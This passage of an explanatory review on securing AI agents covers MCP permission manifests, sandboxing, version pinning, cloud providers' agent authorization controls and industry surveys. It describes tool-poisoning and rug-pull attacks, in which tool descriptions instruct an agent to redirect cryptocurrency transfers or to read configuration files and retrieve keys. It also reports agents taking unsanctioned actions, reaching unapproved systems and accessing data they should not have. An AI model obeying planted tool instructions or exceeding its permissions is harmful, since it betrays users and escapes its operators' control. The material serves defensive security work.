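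The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues used one that Ji and colleagues criticise for having only a few simple tools and tasks. Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, which has 52 tools and 214 tasks. They also had an interest in the outcome, since IsolateGPT competes with their own system.

A plausible cause of the false alarms is that IsolateGPT flags calls outside the hub's plan, including legitimate steps that the hub failed to predict. A false warning on nearly one in five of Ana's two-tool tasks would make her more likely to ignore real warnings.

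### Permission lists for MCP servers

An MCP server that runs on the user's machine often inherits all of the user's rights. Bühler and colleagues propose that each server come with a manifest listing the kinds of access it needs. They modelled this on Android, where an app has to declare its permissions. The manifest uses a fixed vocabulary that covers files, network connections, system functions such as running commands, and devices such as the camera.

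The AgentBound system has two parts, the first of which generates the manifest. A language model reads the server's code and documentation five times, each time drafting a manifest with a reason for every permission. A second model compares the drafts with the code and produces the final manifest. Generating two manifests for each of 296 popular servers cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

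The second part runs the server in a container. The manifest might list permission to read files without specifying which ones, so the user has to approve a particular folder before the server starts. AgentBound then gives the server access to only that folder, the approved network addresses and the approved environment variables, which are settings that programs often use to hold keys. If the agent asks for a kind of access that isn't in the manifest, AgentBound stops the run.

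In one of two accuracy checks, Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Developers accepted 17 and rejected four, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%. Another 71 developers didn't reply, and four discussions were still open. The developers who replied may have been unusually careful about security.

The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated manifests matched them on 96.5% of all possible permissions. For a company that wants to use the generated manifests without review, it is more relevant that only 28 of the 48 were identical to the handwritten versions. Of the 29 differences, 23 were missing permissions, which would probably make the server fail at some task until someone corrected the manifest. The other six gave the server access it didn't need.

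None of this tests the generator on a hostile server. For the security tests, the researchers wrote the manifests themselves or used ones generated from the harmless originals. A malicious developer could write code that appears to need every permission, or include text meant to influence the model that reads it. A company should therefore have a person review the list of permissions, particularly when it would give a simple tool broad access.

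The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time. Once the server was running, the container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on macOS and 0.29 on Linux. These delays are small for a server that starts once and handles many calls. The measurements exclude the time to download and install the server's package.

AgentBound applies the network rules only after installing the package in the container, so code that runs during installation isn't subject to them. Ana's company could avoid this by installing and checking the package in advance, then starting the container from a saved copy with the rules already in force.

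### Misleading descriptions and later updates

A tool's developer can also influence the agent through the tool's description. In tool poisoning, the description contains instructions unrelated to the tool's stated purpose. One server in AgentBound's tests offered only the time of day, but its description told the agent to change the recipient whenever it used another tool to transfer cryptocurrency.

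A server that is harmless when the company reviews it can also become harmful later, which Bühler and colleagues call a rug pull. In one of their tests, the description of a weather tool changed after several calls to include instructions for the agent to read a configuration file and retrieve keys. AgentBound blocked the attack because it limited which files the server could reach, but it did not prevent the description from changing.

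Honest developers can cause problems too. Bühler and colleagues cite a study that found security vulnerabilities in about 7% of 1,899 MCP servers. An ordinary update may also add capabilities the company never considered. If the next version of Ana's ticket tool can delete tickets as well as read them, approval of the old version shouldn't cover the new one.

The company can deal with updates by pinning each tool to the version it reviewed:

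1. At approval, it records the exact version of the tool and of the packages the tool depends on. It also saves a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, the full text of every description and the list of permissions.
2. Each time the tool starts or sends its descriptions, the orchestrator compares them with the record. If anything differs, the agent can't use the tool.
3. When an update arrives, a reviewer receives the changes to the code, descriptions and permissions, and tests the new version in a sandbox with the old permissions.
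4. If the update needs more access, the company reviews it as if it were a new tool.

This works less well for a server that another company operates. Ana's company can compare the description, but it can't inspect the server's code, which may change while the description stays the same. It can still limit the data it sends to the server and the rights that the server's credentials grant.

Pinning also delays security fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that developers of the underlying sandbox software usually had a fix ready when they disclosed a flaw, but the products built on it took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a new version. One product's default version was 399 days old. A company that pins its tools therefore needs someone to follow security notices and a faster review process for updates that fix a flaw without changing a tool's description or permissions.

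### Actions that a sandbox has to allow

A sandbox can stop a script from deleting a finance file by not including the file in the sandbox. It can't stop Ana's email in this way, because the mail tool has to connect to the mail server. An email that promises the wrong refund terms uses the same connection as a correct one, so the sandbox has to let both through.

AgentBound's tests included several cases of this kind. Of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, it stopped eight and part of a ninth. The other five stayed within their permissions or affected only the model's output. The cryptocurrency attack was one of these five, because the agent was allowed to make transfers and the changed recipient broke no rule about files or network addresses. Stopping it would require checking where the recipient came from.

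The problem is worse when an agent has general internet access, because many harmful and useful actions then use the same connection. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs where agents had internet access. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. In a July 2026 security incident, agents from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations affected another company's systems.

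Ana's agent needs only the ticket service, the knowledge base and the mail server for its usual tasks, so her company can block every other destination and have those three services check each call they receive. An agent that does research on the web can't work from a short list of addresses.

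## How far deployed systems apply these controls

Ana's company would probably run its agent on a cloud platform and use the platform's access checks instead of building its own. Surapani and colleagues find that few documented deployments can reliably trace an agent's action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. "Immature" describes some of these controls more fairly than others, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft now offer more than a reader of the review would expect.

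### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for agent authorization and use them to rate several arrangements. The table shows their ratings for a tool server that uses MCP's authorization rules and for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform.

| Requirement | What it means for Ana's request | MCP server with OAuth | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable actions | The email traces back to Ana, not only to the agent's login | Partial | Substantial |
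| Explicit delegation | A written grant names the ticket, the recipient and the time limit | Substantial | Partial |
| Narrowing at each handover | A sub-agent gets no more than the agent had | None | None |
| Limits on accumulation | The agent can't combine permitted records to learn more than the task needs | None | None |
| Validity tied to the task | The permission ends when the agent finishes or Ana cancels | Substantial | Substantial |
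| Enforcement at the call | Code outside the model can refuse the email | Substantial | Substantial |
| Tamper-resistant records | An investigator can reconstruct who authorised the email | Partial | Substantial |

A third arrangement, in which two companies' agents work together without a shared login system or log, is rated "none" on all seven. The researchers put it together as an illustration and found no documented system of this kind.

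They attribute the worst ratings to the parts of these systems passing each other a credential without a description of the task. On Bedrock, for example, one agent calls another under the permissions of its service role, and the second agent doesn't receive a reduced set of the permissions the user delegated.

Surapani and colleagues also rate ten families of mechanism, such as sandboxes and access tokens, and name runtime enforcement and limits on accumulation as the main unresolved gaps. Several families already provide substantial runtime enforcement, and the review rates sandboxing as complete for the machine's own resources, but no standard makes every call in every product pass through a check. No family gets more than a partial rating for limiting accumulation, because no mechanism in the reviewed literature limits the total information an agent uses based on its task.

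The review is a preprint. It is a narrative review, which interprets selected literature and does not claim to cover all of it. Its 89 sources, chosen from about 180, include many preprints. Two authors separately rated the 70 combinations of requirement and mechanism, disagreed on nine and settled those by discussion. The review presents its seven requirements as a proposal for others to criticise.

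Some of the ratings are open to question. Bedrock scores "substantial" for attribution even though its records omit the human user, whom the requirement is meant to identify. Capability mechanisms score "none" for time limits, but they include macaroons, which can carry an expiry time. The review also treats accumulation as less urgent when a company runs a single agent, because authority then passes through few parties. Yet its own example of harmful inference, the personal assistant that combines a user's records, involves a single agent.

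### Amazon's gateway

The review rates Bedrock Agents by its service roles and doesn't assess Policy in AgentCore, a newer Amazon feature. AWS announced its general availability on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). In this feature, a gateway intercepts the agent's tool calls and checks each one against rules that administrators keep outside the agent's code.

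AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how the gateway checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. The gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. In one example, one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A rule can combine the call's arguments, which the model supplies, with facts about the user, which come from a signed login token that the model can't alter. If the rules would always refuse a tool, the gateway removes it from the list the agent receives, so the model isn't told that the tool exists.

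Surapani and colleagues criticise cloud access systems for ignoring the human user and the sequence of earlier calls. This product partly fixes these omissions. Its rules can now use the user's identity. Standard Cedar rules evaluate only the current request, but AWS now also offers temporal policies, which can allow or refuse a call based on the session's history. Ana's company could presumably use one to refuse outside email after the agent has read the absence list.

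The session history depends on an identifier that AWS requires the caller to create and send with every request. If the identifier is missing when a temporal policy applies, the request fails, which is the safe result. But if faulty software sent a new identifier halfway through a task, the gateway would probably treat the next call as the first, unless another check tied the identifier to the task. A history that covers one session also can't detect a customer who opens eight tickets to get eight refunds.

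Standard rules can't check where an argument came from. According to AWS, a policy can use the tool's inputs but not custom context fields. A rule for Ana's email could therefore restrict the recipient to a fixed list. But to require the address on the record for ticket 4127, the company would have to put that address in her login token or check it somewhere else. The gateway also protects only the tools that the agent reaches through it.

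### Google and Microsoft

Google's controls became generally available in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*). Each agent can have its own identity, and administrators grant permissions directly to that identity. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, agent identities differ from service accounts in that, by default, separate programs don't share them, nobody can impersonate them, and developers can't create long-lived keys for them. Google also binds each access token to the agent's certificate to make a stolen token useless.

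This removes the long-lived key of a shared account, but Ana can still use grants that the agent received for Ben's work unless something checks her rights.

Google Cloud says its Agent Gateway enforces allow and deny rules when an agent contacts a tool server, another agent or another endpoint. A rule that lets an agent reach a mail server doesn't by itself determine which customers the agent may email.

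Microsoft's equivalent is Entra Agent ID. HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* gives its general availability date as 1 May 2026. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* distinguishes two kinds of access. An agent working autonomously uses rights that administrators gave to its own identity, while an agent working for a user uses that user's rights through delegated access.

Microsoft blocks agents from holding certain high-risk permissions, including full control of all user accounts. But tests reported in Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found no similar restriction on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An administrator could make an agent the Owner of a resource, giving the agent full control of that resource.

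Microsoft's Conditional Access, which allows or blocks access according to circumstances such as an account's risk level, has another gap. When an agent acts for a user, Microsoft evaluates these rules against the user's token. Entra Diff, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a clarification that rules aimed at agent identities don't apply to this traffic. If an administrator used such a rule to block Ana's agent for suspicious behavior, it would stop the agent's autonomous work, but the company would need a separate control to stop what the agent does on Ana's behalf. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring a service to consider both the user and the agent.

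Under the intersection rule, *E* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*, the three providers help a company enforce the user's rights (*U*) and the agent's grants (*G*), but the company still has to work out what the current task requires (*T*).

### What companies report

A product's availability doesn't show that customers use it well. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers.

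| Survey result | Share |
|---|---|
| Let AI take decisions and actions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| Claim visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems | 84% |
| Can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Agree that they deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |

The 70% figure would include an organisation that had stopped reviewing one routine kind of action but still reviewed all the rest, so it doesn't mean that these organisations have given up human approval. The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative because the same people answered both questions. Many who believe they can follow what their AI does can't reconstruct it action by action, as an investigator would need to after an incident.

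Three-quarters of the surveyed organisations had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval. Similar shares reported that an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have seen, or that it had taken unapproved actions. When respondents chose their two main controls for AI, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top.

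These answers are self-reported, and a "warning sign" may be minor. The commentary on them comes from an executive at Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks inside networks. His recommendation to restrict agents from the outside may well be right, but his employer also stands to benefit from it.

Surapani and colleagues cite a second survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that about three-quarters of deployments may lack accountability altogether. The figure doesn't support this inference, because the other 72% would include an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments.

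### Guidance and binding rules

Most of the published guidance is voluntary. NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its AI centre has summarised the responses to a public request for information about agent security. NIST is not a regulator, so neither creates a duty for Ana's company. The most specific NIST request that Surapani and colleagues discuss is in a concept paper by NIST's cybersecurity centre. The centre identifies authentication, governance and proof of who did what as gaps, and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with.

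OpenAI lists several frameworks that their publishers are extending to agents, including the NIST initiative and the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. OWASP's lists are voluntary, but a customer could require one in a contract.

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* comes from an industry group of leading AI developers and describes itself as a preliminary overview. It advises companies to give agents only the access they need, to require confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to place firm limits outside the model's reasoning. It also discusses a simple rule for higher-risk uses, which is that no agent should have all three of the following:

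- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

Ana's request needs all three, because the agent reads an outsider's ticket, handles the customer's details and sends an email. The rule would forbid the task if applied strictly. The brief also suggests weaker restrictions that fit Ana's case better, such as allowing email only to approved recipients. It acknowledges that restricting an agent's scope can make the agent less useful.

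The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties to keep logs and allow human oversight cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a system used in a sensitive field such as employment isn't automatically high-risk. It may be exempt if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Act also specifies results, such as traceability, and leaves the design to the provider. No regulation mandates the seven requirements in the review.

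### Whether familiar methods are enough

OpenAI tells security managers that "the underlying concepts should be familiar", and its guide builds on identity management, secure software development and zero trust, in which a service verifies every request, even from inside the company's own network. OpenAI argues that agents need extensions of existing methods, such as a separate identity for each agent and credentials limited to a task. Amazon's gateway supports this argument because it uses an ordinary access-rule language to control an agent's tool calls.

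Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that extension is enough, because an agent has no fixed program from which to write a policy in advance. They also think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a component as unpredictable as a language model. The Forum's brief makes the related criticism that the designers of OAuth and similar identity systems assumed predictable applications and a single authenticated principal.

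Follow-up requests are difficult to handle securely. Suppose the browser agent has commented on issue 745, and the user then asks it to summarise the issue. The system could clear the agent's context and write a new policy from the second request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses everything it learned. If the system keeps the context, it has to write the new policy when the context may contain an attacker's text.

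Christodorescu and colleagues also examine 11 attacks on real agent products and identify which established security principles each one violated. Data theft through Microsoft Copilot, for instance, involved failures of least privilege, complete mediation and information-flow control. OpenAI's side could cite these cases too, because principles from the 1970s describe the failures accurately. But a missing restriction is easier to identify after an attack than to write before the agent has planned its actions.

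The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Both want a firm check outside the model, and Surapani and colleagues, who argue that no classical access-control model fits agents cleanly, still recommend a combination of them. They differ mainly on whether anyone can have the right rules ready when the agent acts. For a repeated job such as answering a refund question, the company can approve a template in advance, and familiar methods then cover most of what the job needs. Those methods don't supply the rules for a request like Alice's to-do list, where the necessary actions depend on a document the agent hasn't read yet. OpenAI's own invoice example has the same weakness, because limiting the agent to its task still requires somebody to decide that paying invoices doesn't include renewing the software used to process them.

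### Why adoption is slow

Services usually offer only broad permissions such as mail.send, which doesn't limit who can receive the mail. Any narrower rule about recipients is enforced at the gateway, so a call that bypasses the gateway also bypasses the rule. Hardy's capabilities would prevent this, but Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies them all the way from the user's request to the final tool.

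Writing narrower rules takes work, and a wrong rule interrupts people. The Illumio executive in Zorz's article says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Amazon lets administrators run a temporal policy in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. Administrators can use this mode to find wrong refusals in advance, but the policy protects nothing until someone turns on enforcement.

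Amazon also tries to make rules easier to write. An administrator describes a rule in plain language, and a language model translates it into Cedar. Software then checks that the rule refers to real tools and arguments, and uses mathematical analysis to look for mistakes, such as a rule that permits everything. One of AWS's examples of a faulty rule permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, which can never be true.

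The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In another example, an administrator adds a condition to the exception that blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. The new rule permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have blocked, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. This kind of analysis cannot detect that an administrator typed $500 instead of $50, because either amount makes a valid rule.

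Delay is a weaker reason for omitting simple rules than for omitting complex ones. Surapani and colleagues say that a firewall compares a request with a fixed table in microseconds, while a check on the task, the chain of delegation and the source of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but they give no measurements. At 100 milliseconds per call, a task with 50 calls would take five seconds longer, which matters little if the model needs several seconds to produce each call. The delay matters more when thousands of agents share one policy server. An attacker could also try to overload the server by causing many borderline calls that need the slower check.

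Incompatible products add to the work of applying these controls. Amazon's rules are written in the Cedar policy language, while Google's gateway uses Google's own allow and deny policies. Microsoft can give an identity to an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, but the customer has to run a software component beside the agent or connect the two identity systems. A company that uses all three clouds would probably have to write its refund limit in several forms and keep them consistent. Licences can also be an obstacle. Microsoft requires a paid licence for people who use Agent ID's features, although the agents don't need their own.

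The operator of a tool server has to build the detailed checks, but its customers get most of the benefit when something goes wrong. Surapani and colleagues compare this to the slow spread of website certificates and email authentication, where the work and benefits were similarly split. They also warn that developers avoid official procedures that are harder than the alternative. A developer at Ana's company who faces a policy review and a licence request could paste a shared key into a script instead, and the agent's calls would never reach the gateway.
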